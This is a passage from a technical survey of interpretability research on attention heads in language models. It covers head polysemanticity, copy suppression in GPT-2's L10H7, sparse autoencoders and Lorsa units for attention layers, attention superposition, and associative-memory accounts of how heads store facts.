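The number of functions a head appears to have also depends on the categories used to sort its attention. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open, roughly seven-billion-parameter model, over 102,400 positions in four novels. He used twelve categories, such as "the previous token", "9 to 16 tokens back" and "an earlier copy of this token", and excluded attention to the tokens that heads attend to when inactive. Only one head was close to pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.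 In the median head, the largest category received 23 per cent of the attention.

Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but most of his categories describe distance rather than function. A head that always attends to the subject of a sentence would look diffuse, because the subject may be three tokens back or thirty. When he merged the twelve categories into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure. The census shows that most heads attend at many distances, which is compatible with each head having one function or several.

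### Starting from ablation

Researchers can also classify only the positions where a head affects the prediction. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did this for L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday". They took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and at each position replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average contribution (mean ablation). They then examined the positions where this made the prediction worse.

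The head showed four notable behaviours. It made the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence (succession), the letters of an acronym, a token the head had attended to earlier in the text, or an item further along a sequence than the one it attended to. For example, after the text "known as the Medical Research Council Technology (", the head helped the model predict "MR". Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions, and 28.7 per cent came from none of the four behaviours.

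Raising later items may not be a separate task from succession. Gould and colleagues found that the head's weights generally favour higher numbers over lower ones, so a head attending to "first" would give some support to "third" as well as "second". Acronyms are much harder to explain as a side effect of counting, and they treat succession and acronyms as the clear case of two distinct tasks. They also note that both can apply at once, since a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" might continue with either "Second" or "FLC". If such conflicts are common, the head does not fit the idea that tasks share a head because they rarely occur together.

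Starting from ablation avoids counting attention that has no effect. However, this version selects places where the head helps the model and measures only its direct effect on the answer. It would miss a function that affects the answer only through later layers, which is a serious gap for heads early in a model.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying heads in larger models. It displays a head's attention over many texts and can divide an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5's line-width head, which also joins the pieces of years and long words.

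Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and found separate clusters for the head's three behaviours in its queries, keys and outputs. They treat the analysis more as a source of hypotheses than as a test. Vectors can differ in a direction that has no effect on attention, and two behaviours can overlap in the main directions while differing in the ones the analysis leaves out.

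When the researchers kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head that joins split years attended strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years. The attention patterns and the features involved had suggested that it joins every year the tokenizer splits, from 1000 to 1999. Looking through more examples of the head responding would not have revealed the 1986 limit, because it shows only in cases where the head doesn't respond.

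The answer-selection head was harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that it helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. None of the ordinary-text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included dialogues and other passages where the model was about to repeat something. The principal components showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

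In every example that Luger and colleagues examined in detail, the OV circuit copied information from the attended position. The QK circuit matched a different pair of features in each example. It matched "about to give an answer" with "correct answer" in a multiple-choice question, and other pairs in a sentiment task and a dialogue. The head could be doing one general job or many jobs with a similar form.

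Luger and colleagues tried to decide between these by applying the head's key matrix to the "correct answer" feature and looking for other features that it mapped to nearly the same direction. Most of these features also marked content as relevant, but in much broader contexts than multiple-choice questions. The features were almost at right angles in the residual stream, so the rest of the model can easily distinguish them, but this head treats them as similar. The same test on the line-width head's year feature found only other features about years. This suggests that the answer-selection head has a single general job, but they tested only a handful of examples and have no description of that job precise enough for a new example to contradict.

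The function of another head in the middle layers was hard to infer from ordinary text. It attended mostly between places, people and teams, but often not between those that belong together. For example, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to items that don't fit, and wrote 185 sentences to test this. Each listed five cities as being in a named country, although one was elsewhere. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with about 20 per cent expected if its attention were unrelated to geography.

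The researchers found the reason in the QK circuit. They compared country queries with city keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with its own cities and +0.01 with cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends less to a country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the others.

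Information about which city is in which country can affect where a head attends, even if the head never writes a country's name. Direct logit attribution would miss this because it takes the attention weights as given. But the head may not store these facts itself. Countries and their cities already had a similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, so earlier parts of the model had linked them. The head's query and key matrices reversed the sign of this similarity.

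In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues still could not explain many of the head's examples. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the theory predicts. Other examples had no odd one out or did not involve places. The researchers believe they have found part of what the head does with places, and they needed the specially written sentences to find it.

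### A head with one main job

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known claim that a head has one function across its whole range of inputs. The head is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will appear again, and L10H7 weakens that prediction. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

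Several kinds of evidence support the claim. McDougall and colleagues first sampled positions in OpenWebText, a collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They drew from the 5 per cent of positions where the head helped the model most, which account for half of the head's total benefit. Copy suppression made up 80 per cent of the sampled cases. The researchers counted a case as copy suppression if a token in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most.

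The head's weights also fit the description. For 84.70 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head lowers most when attending to it. In 95.72 per cent of cases, a query representing the prediction of a token best matches the key for that same token. Both calculations assume that a position contains information about only one token, which is rarely true in a running model.

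The most demanding test removed everything except copy suppression. At each position, McDougall and colleagues kept only what the head read from the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit. They then measured how far the predictions moved from those of the normal model, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct effect by its average:

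$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}.$$

The result was 76.9 per cent. In the 1 per cent of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1 per cent.

This is strong evidence that L10H7 has one main function, but it does not rule out others. The remaining 23 per cent could come from small unrelated functions or from copy suppression that does not fit the strict definition. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2 per cent of its effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 per cent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore seems to come from what the head writes besides suppressing the attended token, such as changes to related words. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

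The contrast with head 1.4 is partly due to differences in measurement. For head 1.4, researchers counted kinds of attention, including kinds that rarely matter, whereas McDougall and colleagues weighted everything by its effect on the prediction. If five minor jobs together account for a tenth of a head's effect, the head could look polysemantic by the first method and nearly monosemantic by the second.

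### How a narrow task misleads

A researcher who studies a head on only one task can overlook unrelated jobs that the task does not involve, as with the line-width head. Similarly, a study of days and months would not reveal that L12H0 completes acronyms.

The other mistake is to think a head's general function is specific to one task. Earlier studies described L10H7 as a head that works against the right answer. In sentences about John and Mary, it lowers the score of the correct name, and in repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. Both are cases of copy suppression where the copied token happens to be right. In ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, so lowering its score helps the model's predictions.

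The same head later appeared in research on factual recall, this time favouring the right answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) gave models a false statement, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian", followed by the same sentence without its last word. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together provided almost 70 per cent of the support that heads gave to the true answer over the false one. Both heads attend to the false answer rather than to "Australia", and they help the true answer by suppressing the false one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) confirmed this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

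Two explanations remained. The heads might suppress statements that the model represents as false, which would require some access to the facts, or they might suppress anything the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. They first repeated an experiment in which multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. Taken alone, this result could suggest that strengthening the heads improves the model's recall.

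Campregher and colleagues then changed the prompts so that the first sentence stated the truth. When they again multiplied the attention by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70 per cent of the time, although it only had to repeat it. A head that targets falsehoods should have done no harm here. They also found that the true answer was part of the subject's name in 62 per cent of the original prompts. With the heads strengthened, the model answered correctly in 71 per cent of those prompts and in only 23 per cent of the rest, so much of the apparent recall was probably copying from the subject.

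Multiplying attention by ten takes a model well outside its normal operation, so some of the damage may be artificial. But doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers mostly left the model repeating the false answer, which suggests that the effect depends on these particular heads. The experiment and the evidence from ordinary text make "factual recall head" a poor name for L10H7, because the head can determine whether GPT-2 gives the right language for Australia without containing any information about Australia.

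The two mistakes need different remedies. A broader sample of text can reveal jobs that a task has hidden, but it often cannot settle whether several behaviours are one general job, as the answer-selection head shows. To settle that, researchers need cases where the special and general descriptions would lead them to expect different results, such as prompts that already contain the true answer.

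### Whether polysemanticity grows with model size

The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, because each head in a larger model performs more functions. If so, results from small models would understate the problem in the largest ones. But the review gives no data or citation for the claim. Its only evidence of a polysemantic head is the study of head 1.4 in one small model, which cannot show a trend across model sizes.

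Researchers who surveyed every head in GPT-2 small judged that more than 90 per cent have several functions, so the share of polysemantic heads has little room to rise. A further increase in polysemanticity would have to come from heads having more functions or less related ones. In principle, polysemanticity could rise or fall with model size, since a larger model has more to do but also has more heads.

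The available comparisons tend to contradict the review. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used heads' weights to look for 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share that covered more than one category was 38 per cent in GPT-2 xl, 29 per cent in Phi-2, 20 per cent in both Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, and 11 per cent in both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The share did not change with size within the Pythia or Llama family. It declined only between model families, which differ in much more than size. The method also cannot detect functions outside its list, such as measuring the width of a line.

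Campregher and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-6.9B and found that heads in the larger model depended more on the kind of answer required. L24H5 in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer in prompts about locations and the true one in prompts about languages. Its average effect over all prompts was almost zero, so a search for important heads could easily miss it. Campregher and colleagues take such heads as a sign that larger models have more specialised heads, but ask for tests on several sizes within one model family. However, a head that has opposite effects for locations and languages might be doing two things, so greater dependence on the kind of answer does not show that a head has fewer functions.

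A better test would apply the same texts and the same definitions of behaviour to several sizes of one model family. This became easier in June 2026, when Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) that HeadVis was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Sorting that many heads by hand would take too long, and automatic sorting would need rules that classify most of a head's attention.

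## Splitting attention layers into learned features

A researcher who sorts a head's attention by hand can find only the behaviours they have already listed. Since 2024, researchers have also trained auxiliary networks to learn these behaviours from data, usually for a whole attention layer at once. These networks rewrite the layer's output as a sum of a few simple parts chosen from thousands, and researchers then trace each part back to the heads that produce it. The best-known estimate of how many heads are polysemantic comes from this method, as do the main claims to have found attention superposition in real language models.

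### Training a sparse autoencoder on a layer's heads

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each layer has 12 heads, and at each position every head produces a short vector of 64 numbers before its output matrix expands it. Joining the 12 short vectors end to end gives one vector $z$ of 768 numbers.

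The autoencoder first computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and then rebuilds $z$ from the strengths:

$$f_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i), \qquad z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts $w_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original across a very large sample of web text. It also penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. Most of the autoencoders have 24,576 features, but on average only 3 to 21 are active at a position, depending on the layer.

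Because $z$ consists of 12 blocks, one per head, so does each direction $d_i$. Kissane and colleagues use the length of a block as a measure of how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature $i$ that they credit to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

If a layer had two heads and a feature's blocks had lengths 0.8 and 0.6, the heads would get 57 and 43 per cent of the credit. With 12 heads, many small blocks can together outweigh a large one. If a feature had a block of length 0.9 in one head and equal blocks in the other eleven, the main head would get only 38 per cent of the credit, although it accounts for 81 per cent of the direction's squared length. A low share for the main head is therefore poor evidence that a feature depends on many heads.

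A second method measures how much each head contributes to a feature's activation on a particular text. The product $w_i \cdot z$ is a sum of one term per head, and with the attention weights held fixed, each term splits further into contributions from the source tokens. Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to next-word scores.

When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept between 76 and 99 per cent of the layer's benefit, depending on the layer. They measured this against setting the layer's output to zero. They acknowledge that this comparison may be too harsh, which would inflate the autoencoder's scores. Two of the researchers also read examples for 30 randomly chosen features per layer, excluding features that almost never activate, and found a clear explanation for about 80 per cent.

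### Ten features for each of 144 heads

To survey the heads of GPT-2 small, the team took the ten features with the largest share for each head and looked for a common theme. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. The ten features of head 6.9, for example, all concern induction, and those of head 8.1 all copy prepositions from earlier in the text. The features of the other 130 heads seemed unrelated, so the team estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic.

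A finer breakdown of the same survey classes 9 per cent of heads (the same 14) as plausibly monosemantic and 5 per cent (eight heads) as mostly monosemantic, meaning that only one or two of the ten features did not fit. The 90 per cent estimate counts those eight heads as polysemantic. Counting them as monosemantic would lower the polysemantic share to 85 per cent. Another four heads had features that fell into exactly two groups, so "polysemantic" covers everything from heads with two jobs to heads whose features have no visible order.

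Kissane and colleagues checked one of the 130 heads, head 10.2, without using an autoencoder. Its features suggested two jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicting the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web links. They wrote prompts for each job, ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, and measured how much worse the predictions became. Ablating head 10.2 worsened the predictions most for both jobs. This is good evidence that the model uses the head for both, and it is hard to think of a natural description that covers the two. The check covers only this head, so it does not validate the survey as a whole.

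The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A head whose main job fills all ten places will look monosemantic however many smaller jobs it has. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat unrelated features as evidence against a single job, but related features as only weak evidence for one. A reader can also miss what ten features have in common. Each of head 5.10's features responds to a particular kind of context and raises the scores of words that belong to it. The survey counts the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the head could have the single, general job of keeping track of context. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "at least 90%", which is too strong because this second kind of error could make the true figure lower.

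An autoencoder may also learn features that the model does not use. It is best to use features only to form hypotheses, then test those by other means, as with head 10.2. Kissane and colleagues did this twice more in GPT-2 small. The features of heads 5.1 and 5.5 both involved induction, but those of 5.1 seemed to require at least two matching tokens before the copied one. The researchers found such cases in ordinary text and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only one remained. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's average was still 0.43.

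The other test concerned sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified it. Three features suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of the two relevant attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had different names and spacing but the same order around "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the only difference in the replacement sentences was "alongside" instead of "and", it kept about 43 per cent.

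On these sentences about names, the autoencoders performed worst on the later layers, where their reconstructions were inadequate. These layers contain the heads that write the answer, so good reconstructions would matter most there for studying factual recall. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the later layers have many rare features of the form "the name X is next", which are hard to learn from general text. They also suspect that the autoencoders missed some features of the copy-suppression heads, which include L10H7. If the same applies to countries and cities, a search through learned features could miss a fact that the heads carry.

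### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

An autoencoder takes the heads' output as its input, so it cannot explain why they attended where they did. He and colleagues tried to include the attention step in Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), developed in 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026. Lorsa receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output using many more heads, each of them simpler and here called a unit.

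Each unit $u$ has its own attention weights $A^u_{ij}$, but it reads only one direction, $v_u$, and writes only one direction, $o_u$. Its strength at position $i$ is a single number:

$$s_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A^u_{ij}\,(v_u \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} s_i^u\, o_u .$$

At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest strengths contribute. For a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, Lorsa has just over 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it has nearly 33,000 units, of which 128 are active. In both cases, Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

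Ideally, each unit would have its own simple QK circuit. Results became much worse, however, when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. They kept the full size and saved parameters by making groups of 64 or 128 units share one QK circuit. Units in a group therefore attend to the same positions and differ only in what they read and write. The group closely resembles an ordinary head that can use only a few of its output dimensions at once.

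He and colleagues trained Lorsa on 800 million tokens of text for each model, minimising the squared difference between its output and the original layer's. In one comparison on Pythia-160M, about 11 per cent of the variation in the layer's output remained unexplained, rising to 12.4 per cent when Lorsa's QK circuits were fixed to those of the original heads. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original circuits do not contain. However, the rise is small, and a circuit absent from the original layer can improve the match without showing how the layer itself produces its output.

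To measure how understandable the units are, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation from a unit's strongest examples and then use it to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. They compared Lorsa with autoencoders of the same size in 24 tests across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

Lorsa also recovered familiar behaviours, including succession and copy suppression, and showed in detail how Llama-3.1-8B reads the numbers in "36+62=". Three units read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. No single unit identifies the number, so even a good explanation of one unit would describe only part of the function.

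Most Lorsa units are inactive, and so are most features in the attention autoencoders that He and colleagues trained. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random starting weights, which are not matched to the limited set of directions in which attention outputs mainly vary. Starting each group of units from the directions and QK weights of one original head left far fewer units inactive and improved reconstruction. This initialisation might also make units more likely to stay tied to one head, which would affect any count of how many heads a unit spans.

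### How many heads a unit spans

He and colleagues estimated how much of each unit's output comes from each original head in Pythia-160M, averaged over more than a million tokens. They found the smallest number of heads that together account for over 90 per cent of that output.

| Original heads needed | Approximate share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

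According to the paper's main text, about 25 per cent of units are spread across several heads. By this count the share is about half, with about a quarter of units needing exactly two heads and another quarter needing three or more. The share also depends on the threshold. A unit that gets 85 per cent of its output from one head and 6 per cent from another counts as spread over two, although most people would probably credit it to the first.

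A unit can also span two heads because both perform the same function. One of the paper's examples is a unit that performs induction for the word "you". It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M, both of which He and colleagues list among the model's most prominent induction heads. Someone studying either head alone would have a good chance of discovering induction.

### Multitoken transcoders

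Jermyn and colleagues first tried to train a wide replacement layer similar in spirit to Lorsa, but ran into training difficulties they could not resolve. They then turned to a simpler design, the multitoken transcoder, which borrows the attention patterns of the original heads. Each feature $k$ has an encoder that computes its strength $f_k(x_j)$ at the source position, a set of weights $m_{kh}$ that mixes the heads' patterns, and a direction $d_k$ that it writes at the destination:

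$$\text{output}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_{kh} A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j).$$

In transcoders with 100,000 features trained on an 18-layer transformer, one feature attends to whatever is surprising in its context, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Another tracks negative sentiment that a later word is about to reverse.

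The design has two advantages over an autoencoder on the layer's output. Researchers can see what activates a feature at the source as well as where the feature writes. Each feature also has a fixed mixture of heads, given by the weights $m_{kh}$, whereas with an autoencoder each head's contribution to a feature changes from prompt to prompt. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that the information a layer moves is linked to where the layer moves it. Features learned without regard to attention were harder to interpret once they had to pass through the heads.

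A transcoder still cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because it takes the attention patterns as given. If the model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the right option, the transcoder can describe how the model copies the answer but not how it chooses the option. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break up the QK circuits separately, into pairs of one query direction and one key direction. These pairs did not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what they did reproduce.

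The transcoders also cover one layer at a time. In a separate experiment, one autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that some functions involve heads in different layers. Neither a single-layer transcoder nor Lorsa would show such a function as one unit.

To test for attention superposition, the researchers compared ordinary transcoders with a version that had to assign each feature to a single head. At the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. In the update's conclusion, the researchers report greater confidence in attention superposition, but when discussing the experiment they call the result only a "moderate update" towards it.

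Duplicate heads could account for some of this difference. If two heads both copy "Smith" in the same text, an ordinary transcoder can represent their combined output with one feature, while the restricted version may need two. An ordinary transcoder can also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's, and Jermyn and colleagues found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Both advantages would exist even if every head were easy to understand by itself. The unrelated token pairs are harder to explain this way, but the researchers identified them by reading examples, and the update gives no count.

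### One function, many units

Autoencoder features, Lorsa units and transcoder features each write only one direction, which makes all such counts hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues point out that this restriction splits functions that need many directions, such as copying and succession. A head that copies "Smith" after one text and "board" after another has to write different vectors in the two cases. Reproducing a function that can write $r$ independent directions takes at least $r$ units.

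In a two-layer model, the autoencoder found hundreds of induction features, such as "'board' is next by induction", each for a different token. Of 586 features that drew mostly on the model's main induction head, 450 passed an automatic check for induction. These 450 are plausibly pieces of one function. But the same head also contributed to code-completion features that had nothing to do with induction, so its features were not all pieces of one function.

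Researchers could try to recombine the pieces by grouping features that use the same mixture of heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features do cluster this way, but that the clusters vary continuously in size. They had expected many small clusters for narrow patterns, such as completing one fixed phrase, and a few large ones for general copying. Without a gap between the two, there is no obvious point at which a group of features becomes one function.

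The splitting also affects claims about factual recall. Suppose a head copies whichever country it finds in the vector at the subject's last token. A decomposition with one output direction per unit would tend to produce a separate unit for each country. The unit for Italy would look far more specific than the original head, but part of that specificity would come from the method, which does not allow any unit to write a range of countries.

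### Whether real models contain attention superposition

He and colleagues give three kinds of evidence for superposition in attention layers: some heads are polysemantic, most heads resist interpretation, and many learned units span several heads. Polysemantic heads are weak evidence, because a head can keep several jobs in separate dimensions without superposition. To show that most heads resist interpretation, they say the survey of GPT-2 small failed to interpret more than 90 per cent of its heads. That misdescribes the survey, which found several apparent jobs in those heads. Their case therefore depends mostly on the learned units that span several heads, as does the case made by Jermyn and colleagues.

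Luger and colleagues also suspect that some attentional features are spread over several heads, but as of May 2026 they had not confirmed an example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break a line work together on a complex task, but they do not qualify because each can be understood by itself. By the same standard, the "you" unit would not qualify either.

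They would also accept a subtler example, in which many heads each have a clear job when they respond strongly but share another function that appears only in their weak responses. Earlier work on neurons found a feature for Hebrew text that was hidden in this way. A study that looks only at a head's strongest examples would miss such a function, so the lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence that attention superposition is rare.

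One feature from the two-layer model shows how hard it can be to tell whether several heads form a single unit. The feature is active in questions that begin with "Which", and several heads contribute to it. The three most important all take their information mainly from the word "Which". But when the word occurred twice, one head attended mostly to the later occurrence and another attended about equally to both. The heads might be parts of one unit, or they might do slightly different things that happen to add up. The researchers who found the feature did not think they had enough evidence to decide.

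They also suggested that a model might spread a function across several heads for reliability, rather than to save space. If every head has several functions, one may sometimes interfere with another in the same head. Giving the same function to several heads whose other functions differ would protect the model, because interference is unlikely to affect all of them at once. This would produce many units that span heads, even in a model with enough heads to give each function its own.

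Current evidence makes it likely that models often spread the production of one output direction over several heads, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so because they have more attentional features than room for them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also finds weight components that usually span several heads, but it does not settle why. Luger and colleagues suggest applying the existing decompositions to a few early heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head should then split into three features. If these drew on that head alone, the head would be polysemantic without superposition. If they also drew on other heads, researchers would have a specific case to examine.

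### Learned attention units on a factual prompt

The team behind Lorsa has since combined it with transcoders for the MLPs. In the result, which they call a complete replacement model, learned units replace both kinds of layer. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the website can now generate graphs from such a model for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. Each graph shows how learned features affect one another and the answer on one prompt, with attention units as a separate type of node.

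Neuronpedia illustrates the method with a standard factual prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model has to combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Earlier graphs of this kind had learned features only for the MLPs, so they showed information moving between tokens as unexplained links. With attention units added, researchers can ask which unit carries information about Texas to the end of the prompt, and where that unit attends.

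A graph for one prompt provides evidence about transport but not specificity. Lorsa units can also span several original heads, so tracing a fact to one unit does not by itself show which head in Qwen3-1.7B to ablate.

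## What a head's weights can store about facts and relations

Sampled text can reveal a head's function only if the text triggers it. A head's weights do not change with the text, so researchers have also looked for functions in the weights. For factual recall, the relevant weights are mainly those of the OV circuit, which could map a vector for the Colosseum to an output that raises the model's score for "Italy".

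### Storing facts as a sum of products

An associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$. Multiplying a value by its transposed key gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all the pairs:

$$M = \sum_n v_n k_n^{\top}.$$

To look up a key, we multiply the memory by it. If the keys have length 1, the result is the right value plus interference from every other key that is not at right angles to this one:

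$$M k_m = v_m + \sum_{n \neq m} v_n\,(k_n \cdot k_m).$$

Suppose we want to store the countries of three landmarks. The Colosseum has the key (1, 0), the Taj Mahal (0, 1) and the Eiffel Tower (0.6, 0.8). The values for Italy, India and France are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to each other. The sum of the three products is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

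Each readout gives a score for Italy, India and France, in that order. The last column of the table shows what happens if we try to move the Taj Mahal to Italy by changing the second column of the matrix from (0, 1, 0.8) to (1, 0, 0.8).

| Landmark | Original readout | Readout after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | (1, 0, 0.6) | (1, 0, 0.6) |
| Taj Mahal | (0, 1, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0.8) |
| Eiffel Tower | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | (1.4, 0, 1) |

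The original memory gives the right country every time, although France comes close for the Taj Mahal. After the edit, it gives Italy for the Taj Mahal, but also for the Eiffel Tower.

A more careful edit would not help, because the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.6 times the Colosseum's plus 0.8 times the Taj Mahal's, and its readout is always the same mixture of their readouts. Any matrix that maps both the Colosseum and the Taj Mahal to Italy must also map the Eiffel Tower there. A real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and its keys overlap much less, but the facts still share the same entries of the matrix, so the Taj Mahal fact can't be isolated in a single entry or column.

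### How much fits in one matrix

A matrix with $d$ columns could store only $d$ pairs if all the keys had to be at right angles to each other. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a $d \times d$ matrix can store nearly $d^2$ pairs if the keys and values point in random directions and no two keys share a value. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positive or negative. Most other pairs therefore add an error of about $1/d$, the product of two such dot products, to a wrong answer's score. With $N$ pairs, these errors partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which is small compared with the right answer's score of 1 until $N$ approaches $d^2$.

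The logarithmic factor that "nearly" leaves out can be large in practice. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition as $d^2$ being much greater than $N(\log N)^4$. When Nichani and colleagues trained such memories, they needed only $d^2$ proportional to $N \log N$.

A head's OV matrix has a lower capacity because everything passes through the head's short vectors. If these have length $d_h$, the limit is roughly $d_h d$ instead of $d^2$. In GPT-2 small, that is 64 × 768, or about 49,000, before the logarithmic factor. That factor could reduce the limit a great deal, but there is probably still room for the hundreds of subject–attribute links that Geva and colleagues found in some heads.

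The sum does not separate pairs by relation. A head could store "Colosseum to Italy" and "Monday to Tuesday" in the same matrix, and as long as it has spare capacity, the second pair takes up no more of it than another landmark would. Storage limits therefore give little reason to expect each relation to have its own head.

In many real relations, different keys share a value. Thousands of landmarks are in Italy, for example, so their keys are all stored with the same value, and all their interference adds to Italy's score. Nichani and colleagues note that this can reduce a linear memory's capacity to as little as $d$. MLPs can limit interference because their neurons are nonlinear. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the MLP in effect raises the similarity between two keys to a power. The Taj Mahal and Eiffel Tower keys have a similarity of 0.8, which falls to 0.41 when raised to the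 fourth power, while a key's similarity to itself stays at 1.

### Attention or MLP weights can hold the same facts

To study factual recall, Nichani and colleagues designed an artificial task. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random noise tokens, and the model has to give the matching answer at the end. If the subject is France and the relation is "capital", the answer is Paris. The model is a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP. They proved that it can answer every prompt correctly with the facts stored in either the attention layer or the MLP.

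The first construction uses only the attention layer. It assigns each subject and relation token to one head, which attends only to the tokens assigned to it. From a subject token, the head's OV circuit writes all of the subject's attributes at once, and from a relation token, all of the relation's possible answers. "France" therefore adds support for Paris and for the French president, while "capital" adds support for Paris, Tokyo and every other capital, so only Paris gets support from both.

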